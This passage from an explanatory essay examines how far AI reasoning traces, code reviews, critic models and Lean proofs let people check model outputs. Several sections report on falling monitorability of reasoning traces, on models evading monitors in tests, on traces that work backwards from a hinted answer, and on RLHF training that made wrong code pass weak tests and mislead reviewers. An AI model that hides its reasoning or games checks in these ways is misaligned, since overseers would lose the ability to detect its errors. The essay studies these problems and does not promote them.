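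Hidden traces also make some published figures hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 had the lowest acknowledgement rate in Mehta's study, at 2.0%, but OpenAI hides the raw trace, so that figure probably describes only the text the company releases.

The companies themselves can read the raw traces, and they use automatic monitors to search them for signs of misbehaviour. This can work even if the traces are incomplete, as long as they contain some sign of the problem. Researchers call this property monitorability. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the documentation for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026), reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

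OpenAI also says in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. The company has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text, and it found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. So the concern is more about how well OpenAI could detect worse behavior in a later model than about Astra's own behavior.

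Astra's reasoning traces may also leave out part of how it reaches an answer. It uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen before the model writes anything. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed, mainly because other companies may copy the technique and take it further, until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has called for an industry-wide standard for keeping traces monitorable.

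### Post-hoc explanation or part of the computation?

Rudin's distinction between post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models predates reasoning traces, and it isn't obvious which category traces belong in. Many researchers treat a trace as if it showed how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on reasoning traces and found that 21.7% relied on this assumption for their methods or safety claims, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

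The case for calling a trace a post-hoc explanation rests on examples where researchers have examined what happened inside the model. In one, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hinted answer, making up an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

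In another example, researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, combining a number near 36 with one near 60. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method: 6 + 9 = 15, write 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. That method justifies the answer but does not accurately describe how the model reached it. However, the model gave this explanation after answering, so it is weaker evidence about reasoning traces written before an answer.

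A reasoning trace can, however, be part of the computation that produces the answer. Language models write a small piece of text at a time, and everything written so far becomes input for the next piece. If a problem is too long to solve in one go, the model can write down an intermediate result and use it later.

*Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers cut text from models' reasoning traces or inserted mistakes, then let the models continue. Accuracy fell sharply on hard problems, especially when the mistake came early, but barely changed on easy ones, even when the researchers deleted the whole trace. This suggests that a trace is most informative when the model couldn't have answered without it, which is a less sweeping conclusion than Amii's own, that nobody should rely on traces even for debugging.

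Traces therefore don't fit either of Rudin's categories well. Some are like post-hoc explanations, except that the model writes them before the answer. The same model may also write traces that it needs to reach its answer, but even those don't make it inherently interpretable. The three-rule list for predicting arrests shows the whole calculation. A trace shows intermediate results, but billions of hidden numbers determine how the model gets from one line to the next, and Levy's participants could hardly tell which lines it was using.

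### Should anyone call it reasoning?

Kambhampati and colleagues think the word "reasoning" has caused much of the confusion, and they prefer "intermediate tokens" (tokens are the small pieces of text a model writes). Their main argument is that training typically rewards a model when its final answer is correct, without checking whether the text before the answer is true or leads to it logically.

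Kambhampati's team also points out that an early version of R1 mixed English and Chinese in its traces, and that DeepSeek gave the released version extra training partly to stop this. So traces look like human thinking partly because developers wanted them to. DeepSeek had also presented as significant a moment when the model wrote "aha". Kambhampati's team replies that the model has no lasting inner state that could suddenly change, and that it carries forward only the text, including the new word. That is a fair warning, but something in the earlier text must still have made "aha" a likely next word, possibly a mistake the model had detected.

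Some evidence also suggests that a reasoning trace can improve a model's answers even when its text is meaningless. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after training that let them write filler, such as dots, before answering. In other experiments, models trained on random or corrupted traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones. *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from Kambhampati's group, concludes that traces help performance but have no meaning that an end user can rely on, and advises against using them for monitoring in safety-critical work.

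This is a good argument against reading a trace as a record of how the model reached its answer, but a weaker one against reading it as an attempted proof, because a reader who knows the subject can still check the steps.

### Language models that people could read

Rudin herself would replace the model. A short list of rules can't do what a chatbot does, but Barez and colleagues cite her argument to support designing language models from the start so that people can follow what they compute.

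OpenAI's attempt is the weight-sparse transformer. An ordinary language model has an enormous number of weights, which set how strongly one part of the network affects another, and almost all of them contribute to every answer. The researchers trained models in which most weights had to be zero, which removes most of the connections. They then removed everything the model didn't need for a given task, leaving what is called a circuit.

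*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found that circuits in weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When the researchers deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the model, the model did far worse on that circuit's task. This is much better evidence of faithfulness than a reasoning trace can offer, because it shows that the model relies on the circuit to do the task.

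A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that researchers could explain a substantial share of the remaining weights one at a time, which they couldn't do for ordinary models.

Sparser models perform worse at a given size, and Barez and colleagues consider it impractical for now to make them large enough to match today's models. The small circuits are also for simple tasks. They might help a developer find out why a model makes one kind of mistake, but they are far from showing a patient why a chatbot recommended a drug. The OpenAI team also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, with links that convert between the two. This might eventually help people study the models they already use.

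Other researchers leave the model unchanged and try to detect unfaithful traces from its internal activity. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate that activity into words at each point in the trace, then train a classifier on the results to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. Rudin's complaint about having two models to troubleshoot applies here too, and someone would also have to check the translation.

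A model can also write the steps and let ordinary software carry them out. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model turns the question into a program, and running the program produces the answer. For the bathroom floor, the program would multiply 10 × 6 ÷ 12 by 20 × 6 ÷ 12 and return 50 square feet. If the model wrote 12 in place of the second part, the program would return 60, and that line would be the actual cause of the mistake rather than just an explanation of it. The method can't show why the model wrote that line, and it works only for questions that can be turned into a program.

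## Program code: errors that pass review

When a model's answer is a program, the reviewer can read every line and run it, but may still not know why the model wrote it that way. Here is a short function in Python, a common programming language:

```
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0:
        return 29
    return 28
```

The expression `year % 4` is the remainder after dividing the year by four, so the function returns 29 for every year divisible by four. Suppose it passes three tests, which check that February has 28 days in 2023 and 29 days in 2024 and 2000. But a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so February 2100 will have 28 days, and the function returns 29.

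A reviewer who remembers the century rule still can't tell whether omitting it matters here. If the author had commented "only for hotel bookings in the next two years", the shortcut would be harmless, and the reviewer would only need to check that no other dates reach the function. If the author had written "for dates in old parish registers", the function would be wrong for 1800 and 1900. If the author had written "every fourth year is a leap year", the reviewer would know that the author had the rule wrong and might have made the same mistake elsewhere.

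The right answer for code depends partly on what the program is for, whereas the bathroom's area was 50 square feet whatever anyone intended. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) lists the code author's intent among the reasons code review is hard to automate.

### What training on approval does to errors

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder to recognize.

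They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to solve programming problems. They had too few human ratings of programs to train the second model on, so they imitated human reviewers, who in a pilot study had judged programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests. Each problem came with 34 tests on average, and the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest.

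They then asked people to judge answers the model gave before and after the training. Thirty-five freelancers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. The students could run the code and write their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers to problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

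| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, from ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, from general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved 14.3 percentage points more of the programs after training, although the programs were hardly more often correct.

Before the training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, but after it they could pass all three to five of the student's tests. In one published example, the later program passed every test the student wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set, while the earlier program passed 58.3% of the full set and was easier to reject. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions. Students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558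 seconds on average, up from 540), so they weren't making less effort.

A model can make these errors without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose the reward for the February function depends only on its results for 2023 and 2024. A version that always returns 28 fails for 2024, so training discourages it. The version above and a fully correct one both pass and get the same reward, so training does not favor the correct one. Training removes the errors that the check can detect and leaves the rest, so a larger share of the remaining errors are ones that reviewers miss.

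Wen's team also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the weak check, rather than RLHF itself, caused the problem.

The experiment's design partly explains the programming result, because the reward imitated the simple tests that reviewers were known to write. Still, the students wrote their own tests, which the model had not seen. The group had only ten students, and the increase in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The models were tiny by current standards and the time limits were short, so the percentages are little evidence of how well an engineer with a whole afternoon would review code from a 2026 model.

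The mechanism is more general than the percentages. It may also explain why Guo's team found so much unsound reasoning behind correct final answers.

A detector that reads a model's internal activity did not solve the problem either. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but when Wen and colleagues adapted it to their own model, it did little better than guessing.

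### Critiques written by a model

A reviewer who is short of time could get help from a second model that reads the code and lists its faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to do this (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

The researchers needed bugs whose location they knew, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into code written by ChatGPT and describe each. The contractors also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. A second collection contained natural bugs, which ChatGPT had made itself and a contractor had already caught.

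Other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, then reviewed the code without help, taking about 50 minutes for each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The researchers think this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved. On the natural bugs, raters who didn't know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human one 63% of the time.

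The models also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did, though CriticGPT did so less often than ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one.

In another condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and edited it. Their critiques were much more complete than those of contractors working alone, and about as complete as CriticGPT's own but with fewer invented bugs. The contractors deleted the model's comments more often than they added new ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

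Natural bugs that a contractor has already caught tend to be the easy ones, so it is a harder test for a critic to find errors that a person missed. The researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again using the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

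That comparison makes the critic look a little better than it should, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers flawless-rated answers in general. About three-quarters of the flags also led to no large change in the rating. Even so, the critic found serious errors in answers that a person had approved.

Critiques from an early predecessor of CriticGPT made no significant difference when contractors judged very difficult code. Researchers showed the contractors two solutions to a programming-contest problem, one right and one wrong, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either.

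### Automated review in 2026

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which others review before it becomes part of the main version. Software companies now sell AI agents that do this review. Three benchmarks from 2026 give very different figures for how much the agents catch.

*Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested whether agents raise the same issues as human reviewers, and the agents identified about 40% of those issues. Human reviews are a questionable standard, because reviewers miss problems and also complain about matters of taste.

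The other two benchmarks use bugs that somebody later confirmed. Pereira's team took 174 known bugs in open-source Python projects, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and asked agents to review that pull request. The best agents found about a third of the bugs, even though the team had removed any that nobody could have inferred from the code change.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results on 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the known bug among its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. The best agent also caught 64.2% of the bugs that had passed human review and that humans found only after the merge.

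Newer models explain part of the difference between the two teams' results. Yang's agents could also explore the whole project and run code, while the simplest agents in Pereira's study made a single pass over the changed lines.

Results on open-source code may be too optimistic. When Yang's team added 800 tasks from one large company's private code, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. The team attributes this partly to private code having more bugs that a reviewer can recognize only by knowing the rest of the project. That code also could not have been in the models' training data.

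Neither study gives a proper false-alarm rate. Every pull request in Yang's benchmark contains a known bug, so the results don't show what the agents would write about clean code. If an agent makes five comments and one identifies the bug, the other four could describe real problems or be false alarms.

Pereira's team comes closer by measuring the share of comments that are useful, whether or not they name the known bug. Two agents found about the same share of bugs (33.7% and 33.0%), but the first agent's share of useful comments was 17 percentage points lower, so its users would have to read far more unhelpful comments to find about as many bugs. Google's Gemini Code Assist made useful comments 78.0% of the time but found only 8.1% of the bugs. A team that judged it by whether its comments made sense would be satisfied and would miss nearly all of these errors.

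The usefulness scores are uncertain. Three language models assigned them, and some consistently gave higher scores than others. When three expert developers labelled 60 of the comments, pairs of developers agreed on 48% to 75% of them.

*CR-Bench* (2026), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, describes the choice between missing serious bugs and giving developers too many comments. It reports that noisy comments slow developers down and discourage them from using the agents.

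Yang and colleagues cite two studies of people using automated reviews. In a controlled experiment, the reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues, but did not help them find more of the serious ones or save them time. In a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, developers acted on many of the automated comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

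The agents also sometimes accepted misleading pull request descriptions or code comments. A stated reason can therefore hide a bug as well as reveal one. For example, a reviewer would stop checking the February function if they believed a comment saying it "handles all leap years correctly".

### A second black box

Rudin's complaint about having two models to troubleshoot applies to critics too, since nobody can follow how CriticGPT decides that a line is wrong.

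A reviewer doesn't need to trust a critic model if it names a bug that the reviewer can check. McAleese and colleagues give an example in which ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from a folder called `/safedir`. Its code checked whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT pointed out that someone could get around this check by giving another folder a similar name. A reader can confirm that in seconds, without knowing how CriticGPT found the bug, because `/safedir_private/passwords.txt` also starts with "/safedir".

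This works much better for some comments than for others. In another of the paper's examples, CriticGPT made two specific criticisms of a function that encrypts text: that a library's name could clash with that of an older, insecure library, and that the code threw away a tag needed to detect tampering. The researchers note that at least one of these comments is invented but don't say which, and a reader who knows little about encryption would have trouble telling. That reader is in much the same position as the people who saw arguments for and against an answer to an exam question they couldn't solve.

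The reply also covers only the bugs that a critic reports. If the critic reports none, the reviewer has nothing to check and must rely on the critic's past performance, which in the figures above ranges from catching most known bugs to catching one in twelve. Pereira's team recommends that agents assist human reviewers but not decide what gets merged, because even the best agents in its study missed most of the known bugs.

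### Tests as a substitute for reasons

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. It doesn't require an explanation of how the program works or why its author wrote it that way, and how persuasive the code looks doesn't affect whether the program passes.

But each test covers only the inputs that someone thought of. A test for the year 2100 would have exposed the error in the February function, and a computer could check every year up to 9999 in a moment. Most programs have far too many possible inputs for that. A function that takes two ordinary 32-bit numbers has about 18 quintillion, and checking them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. A formal proof can cover every input at once, but most software doesn't have one.

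The person who writes a test also has to decide what the program should do, and can get this wrong. OpenAI found many such cases in SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. A model gets a problem description, writes a fix, and succeeds if the fix passes tests that the model wasn't given. Three experts had reviewed each task before OpenAI published the set in 2024.

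OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. At least six engineers re-examined each task. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task was to make a diagram tool recognize Python's type hints. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a working solution failed if it used a different name.

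In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. Models often fixed the described fault but failed because of the other two.

These are false alarms, since a correct answer failed the test. The audit covered only tasks that models had trouble passing, so it was unlikely to find the opposite error, a test that lets a wrong answer through.

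OpenAI recommended switching to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. Its audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, put the figure at 27.4%. Five engineers separately reviewed each suspect task and put it at 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, for similar reasons.

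This time OpenAI did find tests that were too easy. The engineers judged that in 9.4% of all the tasks the main fault was that an incomplete fix could pass, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. A model trained to pass such tests would have the same incentive as the model in Wen's experiment.

A passed test also doesn't show how a model arrived at its code. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which its description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning trace showed that it remembered the setting from the software's published release notes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after some models copied fixes from the projects'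 histories.

Code that a model has copied or remembered can still work well for its users, but it is poor evidence of how the model will do on a new problem. In the `edit_only` case, OpenAI learned this from the trace, because the test result looked like any other pass.

### More code than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens to human review when models write most of the code. It uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

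In the tenth month, the company's own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI. By then, the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
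| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. A silent approval doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong. Even before the target, half of all pull requests got only silent approval, so the company's earlier reviews were not especially thorough either.

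The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers would have reverted much more of the new code if it had regularly broken things in ways that people noticed quickly. The automated reviews may have caught as much as the human ones they replaced.

A revert happens only after someone notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo it. Developers often write a fix instead. Fixes per developer rose to about 2.6 times their earlier level, faster than any other kind of pull request, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They also checked whether developers who submitted an AI-written change were especially likely to submit a fix in the same project within a week. After allowing for how busy those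 developers were, they found no significant difference, but they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files.

The revert rate can also stay low because the growing number of pull requests makes the share of reverts smaller, and the company may have used AI more for safe changes. Reverts per developer did rise, to about 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times.

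Reverts also don't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain, and they leave out faults that nobody has run into yet. If the company had merged the February function in 2025, its fault could have gone unnoticed for the rest of the study and another 74 years.

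## Mathematical proofs: checking an answer without knowing how it was found

A mathematical proof covers every case, unlike a test of the February function, which covers only the years someone tries. If the proof is sound, readers don't need to know how its author found it. Mathematics is therefore a good place to see how much a hidden process matters when people can check the justification for an answer.

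### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%.

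About 42% of the main results (roughly 156) came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data rather than polished papers. The company warned that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

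On 7 October, a day after releasing 722 manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements.

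Readers can see very little of how the model found its results. Leech and colleagues could find prompts for only ten results, and a compressed summary of the model's attempts at those ten.

### How a program checks a proof

Here is a very small theorem in Lean. It states that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number.

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k :=
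  ⟨n, (Nat.two_mul n).symm⟩
```

The first line is the statement: for every natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on), there is a natural number k such that n + n = 2 × k. The second line is the proof. It offers a value for k, which is n itself, followed by evidence that this value works. Lean checks it like this:

1. The proof offers n as the value of k. It is a natural number, so it is allowed.
2. With that value, the proof still has to show that n + n = 2 × n.
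3. `Nat.two_mul` is a theorem that Lean's library already contains. For this n, it gives 2 × n = n + n.
4. `.symm` swaps the two sides, which gives exactly what step 2 needs. Lean accepts the proof.

If the author had chosen n + 1 for k, the proof would have had to show that n + n = 2 × (n + 1). That equation is false, so Lean would have rejected the proof even though the theorem is true.

Lean checks a proof, even one of a thousand pages, by using a small core program to test each step against fixed rules. A person or a language model can write the steps, using any method. Anyone with a copy of the file can rerun the check. Unless the core program has a bug, a proof that passes shows that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, the basic assumptions it starts from.

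### What the check leaves out

noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) describes three gaps in this guarantee. An author can add an axiom that assumes the very thing that needs proving. An author can also write `sorry` in place of a missing step, and Lean will let the gap through with a warning. Both are easy to catch, because Lean can list every assumption that a proof uses.

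The formal statement may not mean what its author intended, and this remaining gap is much harder to close. Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns the number of days in February, and a Lean theorem that it returns 29 for every year divisible by four and 28 for every other year. The theorem is true and has a short proof, but the function returns 29 for 2100, when February will have 28 days. The programmer forgot the century rule in both the function and the theorem.

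Lean's conventions can also mislead authors. For natural numbers, Lean treats 3 − 5 as 0, because no natural number is below zero. Someone who forgets this could prove a theorem about a different quantity from the one they intended.

Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the match is usually much less work than checking the proofs, since a statement and its definitions are shorter. But it requires someone who knows both the subject and Lean, and no program can do it alone, because the intended meaning exists only in people's heads and in ordinary writing.

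An earlier result had shown that the formal and written versions of a proof can differ. On 8 September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17.

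Four weeks later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof does not match the proof in the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, so the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has not checked the proof that mathematicians read in the paper.

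Another dispute is about what a result means. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of modern physics, exists in the strict mathematical sense. A committee of five physicists held back the 1,147-page proof because they wanted to be convinced it was correct, and released it about a month later.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments mainly check whether the Lean version matches the claims stated in words. He disputes OpenAI's description of one part of the material as completing the Standard Model of particle physics, because the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. He also denies that the work solves half of the official prize problem.

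Woit is a hostile critic who calls the whole announcement a publicity stunt, and other physicists may judge it differently. Lean can't settle this disagreement, because an announcement can exaggerate what a theorem achieves even when the proof is correct and the theorem is described accurately.

### What expert readers found, and how long it took

More than half of the 372 main results had no Lean proof, so mathematicians have to check those proofs by reading them. An expert skips the routine steps and concentrates on the places where such arguments usually fail. Unlike Lean, the expert can also notice that a definition is odd or that the theorem is less interesting than its title suggests. But major results typically need months or years of review, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

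Mathematicians also miss errors in proofs. *As A.I. Makes Strides in Mathematics, Mathematicians Urge Caution* (2026), a New York Times article, reports that journal editors already complain of a flood of plausible AI-generated proofs whose errors are hard to spot.

In August, OpenAI released ten results in a 249-page document, each with a Lean proof. According to Scientific American, experts who read it over the following days found that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This contradicted the company's statement that there had been no progress on the main result of each problem for at least a decade. Checking the proofs in Lean could not have revealed the missing citations, because they don't make a proof wrong.

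The sign error in October was discovered in less than a day, but reports differ on who found it. Infobae credits experts, while Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit. Lean would have rejected any step that depended on the wrong sign. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

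The other errors may take longer than a day to find, since the easiest ones tend to turn up first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If one expert needed a month to read each of the roughly 216 main results without a Lean proof, reading them all would take that expert about 18 years.

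Some of the manuscripts are hard to follow, and a reader who can't follow a proof can't confirm or refute it. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him.

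The share of published proofs that are wrong also depends on how many attempts failed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model really solved 300 of its 4,000 problems, and that checkers wrongly approved 2% of the other 3,700 attempts. Then 74 of the 374 published proofs, about a fifth, would be false. The real share could be much lower, because some failed attempts may produce no proof to approve. But readers can't estimate it without knowing more about the failures, and Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model could not solve. Proofs written in Lean avoid this problem, because a false one has almost no chance of passing Lean's check, however many attempts came before it.

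Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The outside mathematicians Infobae quoted in late November offered expectations and first impressions like these, and none confirmed a particular result. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* said the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted had confirmed the results, but International Business Times reports that the group has not endorsed them.

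### The maze

Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only as far as they let people verify an answer. If so, a Lean proof can be very useful even when nobody can read it. In their maze example, finding a path can mean exploring every corridor, but checking a proposed path only requires following it.

Fok and Weld compare the maze with a well-known family of problems in computer science. One example is deciding whether the points in a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two connected points match. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but if someone supplies a colouring, a checker only has to look at each connection once.

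A valid Lean proof confirms an answer, but a failed proof doesn't refute it. Lean's rejection of n + 1 was not evidence against the theorem, just as drawing a path through a wall doesn't show that a maze has no exit.

An explanation that people can check makes even a poor model useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone who gets 80% of answers right alone, working with a model that gets only 10% right. If this person can always tell when the model is right, they accept those answers and solve the rest themselves:

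0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

The model and checker together get 82% right, although the model is wrong nine times in ten. OpenAI's model is a real example of such a low success rate, since its 372 published families came from about 4,000 problems, or about 9%. A low rate means that finding proofs takes more computing time, but the proofs that a proof checker accepts are no less certain.

Fok and Weld allow that an explanation need not verify everything. A line that covers 90% of the route to a maze's exit would still save most of the work. What counts as verification also depends on the question. Suppose the maze has three exits and the program picks the one nearest the start. A path to that exit doesn't show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing the shortest path to each exit would solve the problem. That doesn't seem to be enough, because a drawn path shows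 that an exit can be reached in that many steps, but not that there is no shorter route, so the person would still have to trust that the paths are the shortest.

An explanation can also verify an answer without describing how the answer was found. People often reach a conclusion by intuition and then work out an argument for it, and the argument can be good even if it played no part in their thinking. Similarly, a mismatch between the Navier-Stokes paper and its Lean proof makes the solution harder to understand, but it doesn't weaken the Lean proof.

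To check an answer, a person must know enough to recognize a correct one, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. Fok and Weld borrow this condition from research on how groups solve problems. Checking a path through a maze, for example, only requires knowing what a wall is. Lean removes most of this requirement for the steps of a proof, since a person can run the program without understanding any of them, but they still have to understand the statement being proved.

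### Does their evidence support the theory?

Their evidence is the table of 29 results mentioned earlier. In the five successes, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the person and model together did better than either alone. People in these studies answered trivia questions or questions from Wikipedia, solved mazes, or took multiple-choice tests with a model whose reasons they could explore interactively.

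Of the 21 failures, 17, including the apartment study, used explanations that show how much each feature mattered. The other three results are unclear because people did just as well without the explanation.

This pattern is very unlikely to be luck. If someone had labelled five of the 29 results "allows verification" at random, the chance of picking exactly the five successes would be about 1 in 119,000. Hindsight is a more serious worry, because Fok and Weld knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification, and they don't describe how they decided.

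Some of Fok and Weld's decisions were close. In a study by Parrish and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions about long documents with the help of written reasons, and the pair did not do better. In a study by Bowman and colleagues, people answered similar questions with reasons from a model they could interact with, and the pair did better. Fok and Weld put only Bowman's study in the group that allowed verification. Being able to question a model may well help people check its answer, but a reviewer who didn't know the results might have put both studies in the same group, or swapped them. If the two were swapped, four of the five explanations that allowed verification would still have succeeded, compared with one of the other 24. So the pattern would hold if a couple of doubtful decisions were changed, but not if many were.

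The paper's text also describes an exception that isn't apparent from the table. Fok and Weld cite two studies in which explanations revealed a model's errors and the person and model together did better than either alone, mainly when the errors were glaring. One of these studies isn't in the table, and the other is among the three where the explanation may have added nothing. An explanation that exposes bad reasoning can help people see when to ignore the model, as with the word "PORTABLE" on an X-ray, even though it doesn't show the right answer. The claim that explanations help only through verification is therefore too strong, unless "verification" also covers finding a reason to distrust an answer.

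The tasks may matter more than the explanations. The five successes were all on questions with definite answers, while many of the failures were on predictions about crime, income or prices. The table can't show whether a better explanation could have helped with those predictions. A fairer test would use the same questions to compare explanations that let people check the answer with explanations that don't, and have someone sort the explanations into these two groups before seeing any results.

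### Where no proof is possible

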